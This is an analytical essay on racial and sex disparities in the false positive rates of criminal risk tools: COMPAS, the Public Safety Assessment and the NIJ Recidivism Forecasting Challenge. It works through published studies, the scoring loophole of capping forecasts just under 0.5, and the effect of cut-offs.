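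The false positive rates for the two sexes are nevertheless almost identical, at 288 of 897 women (32.1%) and 994 of 3,066 men (32.4%), so an audit that compared false positive rates by sex would find no problem.

Chouldechova's identity shows how the comparisons by race and by sex can give such different results. The table lists the ratio between groups for each of the identity's three factors, using ProPublica's original data.

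| | Black defendants relative to white | Women relative to men |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p) | 1.63 | 0.62 |
| Wrong high-risk labels per correct one, (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.85 | 1.66 |
| Share of reoffenders labelled high-risk, 1 − FNR | 1.38 | 0.97 |
| False positive rate (product, before rounding) | 1.91 | 0.99 |

Women reoffended much less often than men, and if their high-risk labels had been as reliable as men's, their false positive rate would have been about 20% instead of 32%. But COMPAS labelled almost as large a share of women high-risk as of men (42% against 47%), so a larger share of women's high-risk labels were wrong. These two effects on the false positive rate cancel out. In the comparison by race, the high-risk label was slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which offset only a small part of the effect of the other two factors.

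A score can overstate women's risk compared with that of men who have the same label, and also wrongly flag Black people who did not reoffend more often than white people who did not. Black women are in the disadvantaged group in both comparisons, but neither comparison gives their false positive rate.

### False positive rates for the four groups

No published table seems to give false positive rates for Black and white men and women on COMPAS's general scale, and they can't be calculated from the separate rates for race and sex. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) provides counts for the violent scale, based on 4,020 of ProPublica's defendants and again using a cut-off of 5. The outcome was a charge for murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery or aggravated assault within two years. The rates below are calculated from those counts.

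| | No recorded violent reoffending | Of these, labelled high-risk | False positive rate | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 1,168 | 387 | 33.1% | 23.4% | 37.4% |
| White men | 972 | 157 | 16.2% | 13.4% | 26.3% |
| Black women | 346 | 81 | 23.4% | 12.0% | 19.0% |
| White women | 313 | 41 | 13.1% | 6.8% | 16.3% |

The racial gap is 17.0 points among men, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 21, and 10.3 points among women, with an interval of about 4 to 16. With men and women pooled, it is 15.5 points. The gap among women is clearly above zero, unlike the gap on PATTERN's general scale. The gap is probably larger among men, but the interval for the 6.7-point difference runs from just below zero to about 13. The two gaps are closer when expressed as ratios, at 2.1 for men and 1.8 for women.

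The false positive rates in this table are probably too low. In a larger sample of 6,454 people, Larson and colleagues report false positive rates on the violent scale of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Pooling men and women in the table's smaller sample gives 31% and 15%, probably because that sample leaves out people whose only new offence was non-violent. It has 1,168 Black men without a violent offence, the same as the number of Black men with no new arrest of any kind in an analysis of the general scale. People arrested for non-violent offences presumably tend to have higher scores than people with no arrest, so leaving them out would lower the false positive rates. It also inflates the base rates, which are 16% overall in the smaller sample and 11% in the larger one.

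Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, give some false positive rates by race and sex for the general scale, counting all new arrests. They ran an automated search for the groups with the largest disparities among 6,172 defendants. The false positive rate was 44% for Black men and 19% for all other men, including Hispanic and Asian men as well as white men. For both sexes together, it was 42% for Black defendants and 20% for others. They also report rates for white women of 38% for the 139 charged with felonies and 21% for the 173 charged with misdemeanours, an average of about 29% when weighted by group size.

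These figures set limits on the missing rates. Black men have a higher rate than Black defendants overall, so the rate for Black women must be below 42%, and the racial gap among women is at most about 14 points. White women have a higher rate than the 23% ProPublica found for white defendants overall, so the rate for white men must be below 23%, and the gap among men is at least 20 points. On the general scale, the racial gap was therefore larger among men, although its exact size among women cannot be calculated from these figures.

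Women had a higher false positive rate than men among white defendants but a lower one among Black defendants. These differences cancel when the races are pooled, so both sexes have a rate of 32%. COMPAS therefore passes a check on sex, much as the tool in the invented example passes a check on a different attribute. A check on race does find a gap, but understates it for men and overstates it for women.

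### Why predictive value was highest for Black men

On the violent scale, Black men have the highest false positive rate, which suggests that COMPAS treats them worst. They also have the highest predictive value, which suggests that its high-risk label is most reliable for them.

The two figures are the same mistakes divided by different totals. COMPAS labelled 618 Black men high-risk, and 387 of them had no recorded violent reoffending. Those 387 are 63% of the Black men labelled high-risk, the lowest share of the four groups, but 33% of the 1,168 Black men with no recorded violent reoffending, the highest share. The order is reversed for white women. COMPAS labelled 49 of them high-risk, and the 41 who had no recorded violent reoffending are 84% of those labelled but only 13% of the 313 white women with no recorded violent reoffending. The label was right more often for Black men, but COMPAS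 gave it to 41% of them and only 15% of white women, so it also fell on a larger share of the Black men who had no recorded violent reoffending.

Differences in base rates account for much of this gap. If Black men had white men's predictive value and false negative rate, their own base rate would give them a false positive rate of 32%, close to the actual 33%. The same calculation gives 24% for Black women, compared with an actual 23%. On PATTERN's general scale, though, base rates accounted for only a small part of the gap among men and none of it among women. The COMPAS result calls for some caution, because the sample inflates base rates and only 8 white women labelled high-risk had a later violent offence.

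Gursoy and Kakadiaris use a single test to check whether the groups are spread in the same proportions across four categories (true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative). They measure the association between group and category on a scale from 0, meaning none, to 1. The result is 0.12 for sex, 0.13 for race and 0.16 for race and sex combined. All three are statistically significant but small by the usual conventions.

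To find the source of the departure, Gursoy and Kakadiaris then compare each count with the number expected if all groups had the same proportions. Black men had 387 false positives when the expected number was 289, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Black women had 81 when the expected number was 74, a difference that chance could explain. From results like these, they argue that the disadvantage to Black defendants falls on the men.

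Their counts do not fully support this. The expected numbers come from the whole sample, which is mostly male and nearly half Black. The false positive rate for Black women (23.4%) is close to the rate for the whole sample (22.6%), so the test finds nothing unusual. But it is ten percentage points above the rate for white women, a difference too large to be due to chance. The comparison with white women is the relevant one for finding out whether a tool's errors differ by race among women.

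### COMPAS against a count of prior offences

The racial gap in false positive rates may reflect both the tool and the people being scored, because a high base rate raises the false positive rate of any tool. Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, separated the two effects by testing a second predictor on the same people.

Their second predictor was simply the number of a defendant's prior offences. They used the 6,150 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data and counted people as high-risk if they had a COMPAS score of at least 5 or, on the alternative rule, reached a cut-off of 2 for prior offences. They chose the cut-offs so that both rules would label similar shares of people high-risk, 39% for COMPAS and 42% for the prior count. The overall results were close:

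| | COMPAS | Prior count |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, all defendants | 66% | 64% |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 29% |
| False negative rate | 45% | 44% |

The two rules gave different labels to 32% of defendants, which suggests that COMPAS does not mostly repeat what is in the criminal record. The rules can disagree this often and still have similar totals, because each may misclassify people whom the other classifies correctly.

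To find where the disagreement affected racial gaps, Chouldechova and G'Sell used a difference in differences:

Δ = (FPR of Black defendants − FPR of white defendants, prior count) − (FPR of Black defendants − FPR of white defendants, COMPAS)

In an invented example, COMPAS has false positive rates of 50% for Black defendants and 25% for white defendants in some group, and the prior count has rates of 22% and 20%. The racial gap is 2 points under the prior count and 25 under COMPAS, so Δ is −23. A negative value means that the gap against Black defendants is smaller under the prior count. The formula keeps the signs of the gaps because comparing sizes alone would show no difference between a rule with a 10-point gap against Black defendants and one with a 10-point gap against white defendants.

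The method starts with all defendants and checks whether Δ varies with sex, age group, type of charge or juvenile record. It splits the group on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of variation, then repeats the check in each part until no further split is statistically significant or the parts become too small. Finally, it undoes splits that make no practical difference. This produced seven subgroups defined by sex, age and type of charge.

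Among young men, the racial gap was large for COMPAS and close to zero for the prior count. Different rates of reoffending cannot explain this difference between the rules, because both were applied to the same young men with the same recorded outcomes. Chouldechova and G'Sell accept that base rates partly explain why the gap varies across subgroups, but not why the two rules differ within a subgroup. They also note that the overall difference between the rules was a poor indicator of the differences within subgroups.

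This finding does not show that the prior count is fairer in general. Young men have had less time to build up a record, so few of either race may reach the cut-off. A rule that rarely labels young men high-risk will have a small racial gap among them, but it will also miss many who reoffend. The comparison does show that a large gap among young men was avoidable in this population. The gap came from the way COMPAS combined its information. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy, or only at the overall racial gap, would have had no reason to look for it.

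### How race, sex and age combine in reoffending

Base rates of reoffending also vary with age. Xiong and Gao (*Technical Report*, October 2026) examined how far race, sex and age explain recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data. They did not study the scores or their errors, but their results are relevant because base rates affect error rates.

In their statistical model, race, sex and age influence a person's criminal record and current charge, and all of these influence reoffending. They then redraw one characteristic at random, keep the rest fixed, and measure how much the simulated outcomes change, on a scale from 0 to 1. Age has the largest effect, at 0.128, followed by race at 0.050 and sex at 0.034. The effect of sex is strongest among people under 25 (0.103) and much weaker at 25 to 45 (0.019) and over 45 (0.026). The effect of race rises with age, from 0.035 in the youngest group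 to 0.049 in the middle group and 0.100 in the oldest.

A second analysis shows the direction of these effects more clearly. It is a regression with a separate reoffending rate for each combination of race, sex and age. Its coefficients imply the following rates.

| | Black men | White men | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 65% | 54% | 45% | 31% |
| 25 to 45 | 53% | 43% | 38% | 42% |
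| Over 45 | 43% | 29% | 23% | 24% |

Black men reoffended more often than white men in every age group, by 10 to 14 percentage points. Black women reoffended more often than white women only among those under 25. They reoffended slightly less often at 25 to 45 and about equally often over 45. All the rates are probably too high, because they match ProPublica's original data better than Barenstein's corrected version. The figures for the smaller groups of women are also imprecise.

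The pattern is similar to the one in the federal prison data. Differences in reoffending rates would raise the false positive rate of Black men relative to white men at any age, but would raise that of Black women relative to white women only among the young. If an auditor found a large gap between Black and white women over 25 on the general scale, different rates of reoffending could not explain it. False positives are also most common among young defendants. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, which checked combinations of race, sex and age, flagged nearly every group under 25 for a false positive rate well above the average.

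### Whether a score should use sex

The simplest way to avoid overstating women's risk is to take sex into account. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The best-known legal challenge to the use of sex in these tools is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had considered his COMPAS scores at sentencing, and argued among other things that the tool's use of gender violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument because including gender made the predictions more accurate, which served defendants as well as the courts, and because Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in choosing the sentence. In 2017 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, as Gursoy and Kakadiaris recount. The decision is limited to due process because Loomis did not argue that the tool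 denied him equal protection, the more natural basis for a complaint about treating men and women differently.

Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp found that the federal probation tool, which leaves out sex, overestimates women's risk. Their finding supports the court's point about accuracy. A tool that ignores sex in effect assigns a woman the average risk of everyone with a similar record, most of whom are men. Skeem and her colleagues therefore warned that such a tool can lead to unduly harsh treatment of women.

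Separate COMPAS cut-offs for men and women would be enough to make the high-risk label equally reliable for both. The score separates reoffenders from others almost equally well within each sex. According to Elements of Data Science's *Fairness by Gender*, a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 71% of the time among men and 69% among women. *Algorithmic Fairness* estimates that the cut-offs would need to be about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. These are interpolations, since actual scores are whole numbers. The error rates would change as follows.

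| | One cut-off of 5 | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, women | 32% | 9% |
| False positive rate, men | 32% | 39% |
| False negative rate, women | 39% | 74% |
| False negative rate, men | 37% | 31% |

The change would mistakenly label far fewer women as high-risk, but it would miss three-quarters of the women who reoffend. It would also mistakenly label more men as high-risk. It would make predictive values equal between the sexes but error rates unequal, the same trade-off as in the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

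None of this need close the racial gap among women. A higher cut-off for women applies to Black and white women alike and leaves the order of their scores unchanged. If Black women who do not reoffend tend to have higher scores than white women who do not, more of them will still be above the new cut-off. Suppose the false positive rates were 40% for Black women and 25% for white women at the old cut-off, and 12% and 6% at the new one. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 6, because the tool would label few women of either race high-risk, but Black women would go from being 1.6 times as likely as white women to have a mistaken label to being twice as likely. (These rates are invented.)

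A correction for sex also averages over all women. In Xiong and Gao's data, Black women aged 25 to 45 reoffended 15 points less often than Black men of the same age, while white women reoffended only 1 point less often than white men. Unless the other items in the score already capture that difference, a single adjustment for women would be too small for Black women and too large for white women. The score could then be accurate for women as a whole and still overpredict reoffending for Black women, as PATTERN does even though it has a separate instrument for each sex.

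Using separate cut-offs for men and women could increase false positives among men. Lowering the men's cut-off from 5 to about 3.4 would raise their false positive rate by about 7 points, and the rate for Black men, already 44% on the general scale, would stay the same or rise.

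## The Public Safety Assessment: a study of six race and sex groups that found little bias

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool, leaves out both race and sex. DeMichele and colleagues compared six groups defined by race and sex and found almost no sign that the same score means different things across groups. They did not calculate false positive rates, so their study does not show whether the PSA has a racial gap in those rates among men or among women. Because they compared every group with white men, they also missed a clear difference between Black women and Black men with the same score.

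### Nine items and three scales

The PSA has separate scales for missing a court date, having a new arrest and having a new arrest for a violent crime. All nine items come from court and criminal records, so nobody has to interview the defendant. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*, list the points for each item, including two that combine or extend others:

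| | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | – | – | 2 |
| Current violent offence and age 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions (1–2, or 3 or more) | – | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
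| Missed court dates in past two years (1, or 2 or more) | 2 or 4 | 1 or 2 | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The points on each scale convert to a score from 1 to 6. On the new-arrest scale, for example, a 21-year-old with a pending charge and no convictions has five points and a score of 4. A 40-year-old with an old misdemeanour conviction, an old felony conviction and a past jail sentence has four points and a score of 3. Courts normally get only a yes-or-no flag from the violent scale, but DeMichele and colleagues analysed the full 1-to-6 score.

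The PSA has no standard cut-off. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* tells each jurisdiction to draw up its own matrix matching scores to release conditions. In Multnomah County, Oregon, the scores affect how closely officials monitor people after release, from no monitoring to weekly phone calls, but judges do not use them to decide whom to detain. A false positive in Multnomah would mean unnecessary monitoring, while in a stricter county it could have harsher consequences.

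### How the study tested for bias

DeMichele and colleagues studied 26,336 people who were in jail in one of three counties in 2017 or 2018 and were released before their cases ended. None of the counties used the PSA at the time. The researchers calculated the scores later from records, so the scores cannot have influenced the judges. The researchers do not name the counties, but the group sizes show that County 1, with three-quarters of the sample, is Fulton County, Georgia, and County 2 is Pierce County, Washington. Only County 3 recorded Hispanic ethnicity, for 165 men and 39 women.

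The researchers first tested how well the scores rank people within each group. They used the area under the curve (AUC). For missed court dates, for example, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of .5 is no better than a coin toss. The researchers count .55 to .63 as fair and .64 to .70 as good.

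The second test was for differential prediction. For each outcome in each county, the researchers fitted four regressions, 36 in all. The first used only the score, the second only the group, and the third both. The fourth added an interaction between them:

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b × score + c × group + d × (group × score)

p is the probability of the outcome, and "group" is 1 for members of the comparison group, such as Black men, and 0 for white men, the reference group. Each comparison group has its own c and d. The coefficient b measures how steeply risk rises with the score among white men, and d measures how much steeper or flatter the rise is in the comparison group. If c and d are both zero, the same score predicts the same risk in both groups. Studies usually report these coefficients as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

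DeMichele and colleagues treated a difference as significant only if its p-value was below .001, instead of the usual .05, because the sample was large and they made many comparisons. This precaution is reasonable because the regressions contain 32 interaction terms, and at the usual threshold one or two would probably look significant by chance.

### The two significant differences

The researchers report 42 comparisons of ranking accuracy, and one showed a significant difference. It was in County 1, where the score for missed court dates had an AUC of .685 for white women and .603 for Black men. These groups differ in both race and sex, so the result does not show whether race, sex or both explain the gap. Among women and among men, the AUCs for Black and white people differed by about .05, and neither difference was significant.

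One of the 32 interactions was significant. On the new-arrest scale in County 1, the odds ratio for the interaction between score and being a Black man was 0.82, so risk rose less steeply with the score for Black men than for white men. The group term was 1.85. Together they give the odds of a new arrest for Black men relative to white men with the same score:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
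| Odds ratio | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

At scores of 1 and 2, Black men had new arrests more often than white men with the same score, and at 4 and above they had them less often. If half of white men with a score of 5 had a new arrest, about 40% of Black men with that score would. The study's results section describes this crossover correctly, but its discussion section says only that the tool underpredicted new arrests for Black men. That is true at the low scores, but the tool overpredicted at the high scores, where a court is most likely to impose restrictions.

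*Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues, 2023), a separate report on Fulton County, has a similar problem. It tested race and sex one at a time and concluded that the new-arrest scale overpredicts for white people. But its plot shows that, at a score of 6, about 60% of white people and 50% of people of color had a new arrest, which by the usual definition is overprediction for people of color. Few white people had scores that high, so the estimates are imprecise. The six-group study found that this pattern comes mainly from men. The lines for Black and white women have nearly the same slope.

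DeMichele and colleagues conclude that the PSA works similarly across the six groups and that their findings support its use. They point out that the scores ranked people at least fairly well in almost every group, and that the group with the highest average score usually had the highest rate of the outcome. A check on 4,727 people whose cases were still open at the end of 2019 did not change the conclusions.

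### How the reference group hides differences

Every odds ratio in the regressions compares a group with white men. In County 1, among people with the same new-arrest score, the odds ratios for a new arrest were 1.11 for Black men, 0.91 for white women and 0.85 for Black women. None of these differences from white men was significant at the .001 level. But the odds were higher for Black men than for white men and lower for Black women, so Black men and Black women differed more from each other than either group did from white men.

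Dividing 0.85 by 1.11 shows that Black women had 0.77 times the odds of Black men with the same score. The 95% interval, estimated from the group sizes and arrest rates, is about 0.70 to 0.84, so the p-value for this difference would be well below the .001 threshold. The Fulton County report by DeMichele and colleagues compared all women with all men and found that women had 0.79 times the odds of men with the same score, with p below .001. This check on sex alone found overprediction for women that the six-group regressions, on nearly the same people, did not report.

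The same division compares Black and white people of the same sex. The table shows the results for new arrests, beside the differences in average scores and arrest rates.

| Black people compared with white people of the same sex | Average score | Share with a new arrest | Odds of a new arrest at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| County 1, men | +0.64 | +7 points | 1.11 |
| County 1, women | +0.14 | +1 point | 0.94 |
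| County 2, men | +0.12 | −1 point | 0.90 |
| County 2, women | +0.35 | 0 | 0.92 |
| County 3, men | +0.15 | +4 points | 1.26 |
| County 3, women | +0.24 | 0 | 0.91 |

In all three counties, Black women had slightly lower odds of a new arrest than white women with the same score, but the differences were small and uncertain. In County 1, the interval for the odds ratio was about 0.8 to 1.1. The new-arrest scale therefore shows no clear overprediction for Black women relative to white women, unlike PATTERN's general scale.

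The violent scale, however, probably underpredicts for Black people of both sexes relative to white people, as PATTERN's violent scales do. In County 1, the odds of a violent arrest were about 1.9 times as high for Black women as for white women with the same score, with an approximate interval of 1.3 to 2.8. They were 1.4 times as high for Black men as for white men, with a p-value of .001, which the researchers did not count as significant. With men and women pooled, the Fulton County report found a significant difference in the same direction. Splitting the sample by sex reduced the researchers' statistical power to detect this difference.

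### What the results imply for false positives

Neither of the study's tests measures the false positive rate. The AUC measures only how well the tool ranks people within their own group. If the tool gave every Black man one extra point, the ranking among Black men, and so their AUC, would stay the same, but more of those with no new arrest would score above any cut-off. The regressions would detect that change, but they would not detect a gap in false positive rates that exists only because one group has more high scores.

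DeMichele and colleagues leave error rates out of the Fulton County report because, as Chouldechova showed, these usually differ when base rates do. The Pierce County report, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (2023), makes a similar argument, although base rates there did not differ significantly by race or by sex.

Other studies do compare error rates. *Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (DeMichele and Baumgartner, 2021) compared five error measures by race for 164,597 cases in Kentucky. *Predictive Bias in Juvenile Risk Assessment* (Childs, Peck and Brady, 2024) compared error rates across combined race and sex groups for a tool used with young people on probation.

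The published figures for Fulton County allow a rough estimate by race alone. If a score of 5 or 6 on the new-arrest scale counts as high risk, 895 of the 1,679 high-risk people had no new arrest and were false positives. Among white people with those scores, 50 had a new arrest, which was roughly half, so about 45 were false positives. That is about 2% of the 2,522 white people with no new arrest. The other 850 or so false positives were people of color, about 7% of the 12,741 with no new arrest, nearly all of whom were Black. The gap by race alone is therefore about 5 percentage points, although the researchers reported no overprediction for people of color in the county.

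It is unknown whether that gap is larger among men or women, but the average scores provide limited evidence. In County 1, Black men scored 0.64 points higher than white men, while Black women scored only 0.14 points higher than white women. Most men of both races had no new arrest (72% of Black men and 79% of white men), so much of the difference in men's scores probably also exists among those who were not arrested again. This suggests a larger false positive gap among men, as in PATTERN. In Counties 2 and 3, however, the difference in scores was larger among women, even though Black and white women had new arrests equally often. That would suggest the opposite, but those counties had only 197 and 61 Black women. Average scores also do not show how many people scored above a particular cut-off.

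### Small groups, strict thresholds and people who stayed in jail

A significance threshold of .001 makes false findings of a difference rare, but it also makes real differences easier to miss. In County 2, the missed-court score had an AUC of .500 for white women, so it ranked them no better than chance. In the regression, each extra point multiplied the odds of missing court by 1.19 for white men but by only 1.01 for white women. The p-value for this difference was .003, so it was not significant by the study's standard.

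The study could miss even a large difference in the smallest groups. In County 3, the 95% interval for Black women's odds of a new arrest, relative to white men with the same score, runs from 0.39 to 1.73. None of the 61 Black women there had a violent arrest, so the researchers could not test the violent scale for them.

The study also leaves out people who stayed in jail until their cases ended. In Fulton County, 13,695 people stayed in jail and 20,209 were released, and those who stayed had a higher average new-arrest score (3.30 versus 2.47). Leaving them out could distort comparisons between groups. Suppose judges released Black men only when they had reassuring information not in the score, such as a steady job, but released white men more freely. The Black men released would then have fewer new arrests than white men with the same score, and the tool would appear to overpredict for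 Black men even if it was equally accurate for everyone arrested. The opposite pattern of release could hide real overprediction. DeMichele and colleagues cite research that Black men are the most likely to remain in jail before trial and white women the least likely, so the risk of distortion differs across groups.

The study appeared in *Criminal Justice and Behavior* in 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated its six-group test since. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) ran separate regressions by race and by gender. Lovins and Magnuson also examined race and sex separately, using data on 7,077 people in Multnomah County. In New Mexico, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg's *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2025) compared men with women but not racial or ethnic groups, because race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the sample.

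## The 2021 federal forecasting contest that scored racial gaps separately for men and women

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice ran a contest to forecast reoffending among people on parole in Georgia. It scored the racial gap in false positive rates separately for men and women, and the winning entries had gaps of less than one percentage point for both sexes. These gaps are weak evidence of fairness. The contest counted a person as high-risk only if their forecast probability of reoffending was at least 50%, and few forecasts were that high, particularly for women. Some teams also lowered any forecast of 50% or more to just under 50%, which removed the measured gap.

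### The data and the prizes

The Recidivism Forecasting Challenge used records of more than 25,000 people whom Georgia released from prison to parole from 2013 to 2015. According to *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022), entrants received full records, including outcomes, for about 18,000 people and had to forecast outcomes for another 7,807 (6,857 men and 950 women). Everyone in the data was Black or white, because the National Institute of Justice removed other racial groups, which were much smaller, to protect people's identities. The contest counted an arrest for a new felony or misdemeanour as reoffending.

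Entrants submitted a probability of arrest for each person. The first round covered the first year of parole. The Institute then removed everyone arrested in that year, and entrants forecast second-year arrests for the rest. The third round worked the same way.

The National Institute of Justice's *Putting the results into context* describes the rules of the contest, which offered $723,000 in prizes. Students, small teams and large teams competed separately for accuracy prizes, which were awarded for forecasts about men, forecasts about women and the average of the two. Other prizes combined accuracy with an adjustment for racial bias. Entries for these were ranked separately for men and women, with no average, so a team could not offset a large racial gap among women with a small one among men.

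### The scoring formula

The contest measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.3 has a squared error of 0.49 for someone who is arrested and 0.09 for someone who is not. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone scores 0.25.

For the racial bias prizes, the Institute treated a forecast of 0.5 or more as a high-risk label. It then compared the false positive rates of Black and white people of the same sex:

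Score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR of Black people − FPR of white people|)

*NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA* (Porter and Mohler, 2022) lists a Brier score of 0.1638 and a gap of 0.0047 for the second-year forecasts for men. The formula gives (1 − 0.1638) × (1 − 0.0047) = 0.8323, which matches the score in the report. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the scores do not show which race had the higher false positive rate.

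An entry with a Brier score of 0.19 and a racial gap of 10 points would score 0.81 × 0.90 = 0.729. Without the gap, it would score 0.81. Even a forecast of 0.5 for everyone would score higher than 0.729, at 0.75, because everyone would be labeled high-risk, making both false positive rates 100% and the gap zero. Each point of gap lowers the entry's score by about 0.008, which is a lot in a contest where a few thousandths often separated first place from fifth.

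The Institute penalised false positives because a mistaken high-risk label can lead to excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes. It did not penalise gaps in false negative rates.

### The winning scores

The National Institute of Justice published the winners' scores but not their racial gaps. Under the scoring formula, the gap equals 1 − score/(1 − Brier score), shown here in percentage points.

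| | Winning team | Brier score | Final score | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, year 1 | MattMarifelSora | 0.1907 | 0.8090 | about 0 |
| Men, year 2 | TrueFit | 0.1542 | 0.8397 | 0.7 |
| Men, year 3 | SAS Institute | 0.1490 | 0.8510 | 0 |
| Women, year 1 | PASDA | 0.1554 | 0.8446 | 0 |
| Women, year 2 | IdleSpeculation | 0.1209 | 0.8771 | 0.2 |
| Women, year 3 | IdleSpeculation | 0.1147 | 0.8853 | 0 |

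The Brier scores for the second and third years probably overstate how well such forecasts would work in practice. The data for those rounds included drug tests and employment for the whole time on parole or until arrest, which revealed some outcomes. Porter and Mohler found, for example, that a missing employment record always meant no arrest. In *Accounting for Racial Bias in Recidivism Forecasting, Year 3 Male Parolees Report* (2021), Carroll, Carson and colleagues, the SAS team, advise against using any of the contest's models for real decisions.

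Most entries had larger gaps than the winners. Among entries that lost points for a gap, the average loss for women rose from 0.016 in the first round to 0.025 in the third, corresponding to gaps of about 2 and 3 percentage points. For men, the average loss fell from 0.018 to 0.012. In its summary of the results, the National Institute of Justice took this as a sign that the factors behind racial bias affect men and women differently.

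However, the averages leave out entries with no gap, and for women the number of such entries rose from 10 of 57 in the first round to 26 of 54 in the third. If those entries count as zeros, the average loss for women is 0.013, 0.016 and 0.013 in the three rounds, with no upward trend.

### One cut-off for groups with different base rates

Among the people whose outcomes teams had to forecast, 31.2% of the men and 21.9% of the women were arrested in the first year. In the third year, the rates among those remaining were 20.7% and 15.1%. Accurate forecasts average to the base rate, so when that rate is far below 50%, few people have forecasts above 50%.

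*CATBOOST Models for the Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (Guerrera and Rieksts, 2022) gives the counts for one prize-winning team. The team labelled 741 of 7,807 people high-risk in the first year and 15 of 4,146 in the third. Ten of those 15 were false positives, out of 3,324 people who had no new arrest, so the third-year racial gap depended on the race of those 10 people. These counts combine men and women, but other teams report that very few women had forecasts above the cut-off.

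An invented example shows how this shrinks the measured gap among women. Suppose that, among people with no new arrest, forecasts average 32% for Black men, 29% for white men, 22% for Black women and 19% for white women, a racial difference of 3 points for each sex. If each group's forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, the false positive rates are as follows.

| | Cut-off of 50% | Cut-off of 30% |
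|---|---|---|
| Black men | 6.7% | 56.6% |
| White men | 4.0% | 46.7% |
| Gap among men | 2.7 points | 9.9 points |
| Black women | 1.0% | 25.2% |
| White women | 0.5% | 18.0% |
| Gap among women | 0.5 points | 7.3 points |

At a cut-off of 50%, the racial gap among men is more than five times the gap among women, although the racial difference in forecasts is the same for both sexes. A cut-off of 40% for women would produce the same 2.7-point gap as a cut-off of 50% does for men. White and colleagues similarly attribute the winners' low penalties among women to women's lower base rates and the shared 50% cut-off.

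If an agency uses a cut-off that few women reach, the small racial gap among women is real, because few women of either race are wrongly labelled high risk. But the contest's cut-off of 0.5 was not tied to any parole decision, so the gap at that cut-off does not show how many women an agency would wrongly place under closer supervision if it used the same forecasts with a lower one.

The small number of labels also makes the gap among women unstable. In the first year, 261 Black women and 481 white women had no new arrest. A single false positive among the Black women, with none among the white women, would create a gap of 0.4 percentage points and lower an entry's score by 0.003, more than the 0.0018 that separated first place from fourth in that ranking. Among the 2,846 Black men with no new arrest, one false positive changes the rate by less than 0.04 points.

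### Mohler and Porter's criticism

In *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, published soon after the contest, the two members of team PASDA pointed out a loophole in the formula (Mohler and Porter, 2021). A team can replace every forecast of 0.5 or more with 0.4999. Nobody is then labeled high-risk, so both false positive rates are zero and the gap disappears.

They tested this on part of the contest's first-year data, with men and women pooled. An ordinary linear regression had a Brier score of 0.192 and false positive rates of 4.8% for Black people and 3.0% for white people, which gave a contest score of 0.793. Capping its forecasts at 0.4999 left the Brier score at 0.192 and raised the contest score to 0.808. None of the more sophisticated methods they tried did better.

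Capping forecasts just under 0.5 reduces accuracy only slightly because most forecasts above 0.5 are not far above it. If people with a forecast of 0.6 are arrested 60% of the time, their average squared error is 0.24, and capping their forecasts raises it only to 0.25. In Guerrera and Rieksts's first-year results, about 9.5% of people were labeled high-risk, and 62% of those were arrested. Capping their forecasts would have raised the overall Brier score by roughly 0.0013. Under the contest's formula, capping improves the final score whenever the racial gap it removes exceeds about 0.2 percentage points.

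In the contest, PASDA capped its forecasts for women in every round and placed first, third and second in the women's racial bias rankings. It left its forecasts for men uncapped in the first two rounds and did not place in the top five. In the first year its racial gap among men was only 0.7 points, but this lowered its score by 0.005, more than the 0.003 by which it missed fifth place.

A capped forecast labels nobody high-risk, so it is useless for deciding who needs closer supervision or more help. It also misses everyone who reoffends, so false negative rates are 100% for both races. Porter and Mohler write that they would not have capped their forecasts if the contest had penalised gaps in false negative rates instead.

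A lower cut-off alone would not have closed the loophole. With a cut-off of 0.3, the linear regression had false positive rates of 48.5% for Black people and 35.4% for white people, and a contest score of 0.702. Capping the forecasts still raised the score to 0.798, but it now made the Brier score worse by about 0.01, so a team with a small gap and uncapped forecasts would have had a better chance of winning.

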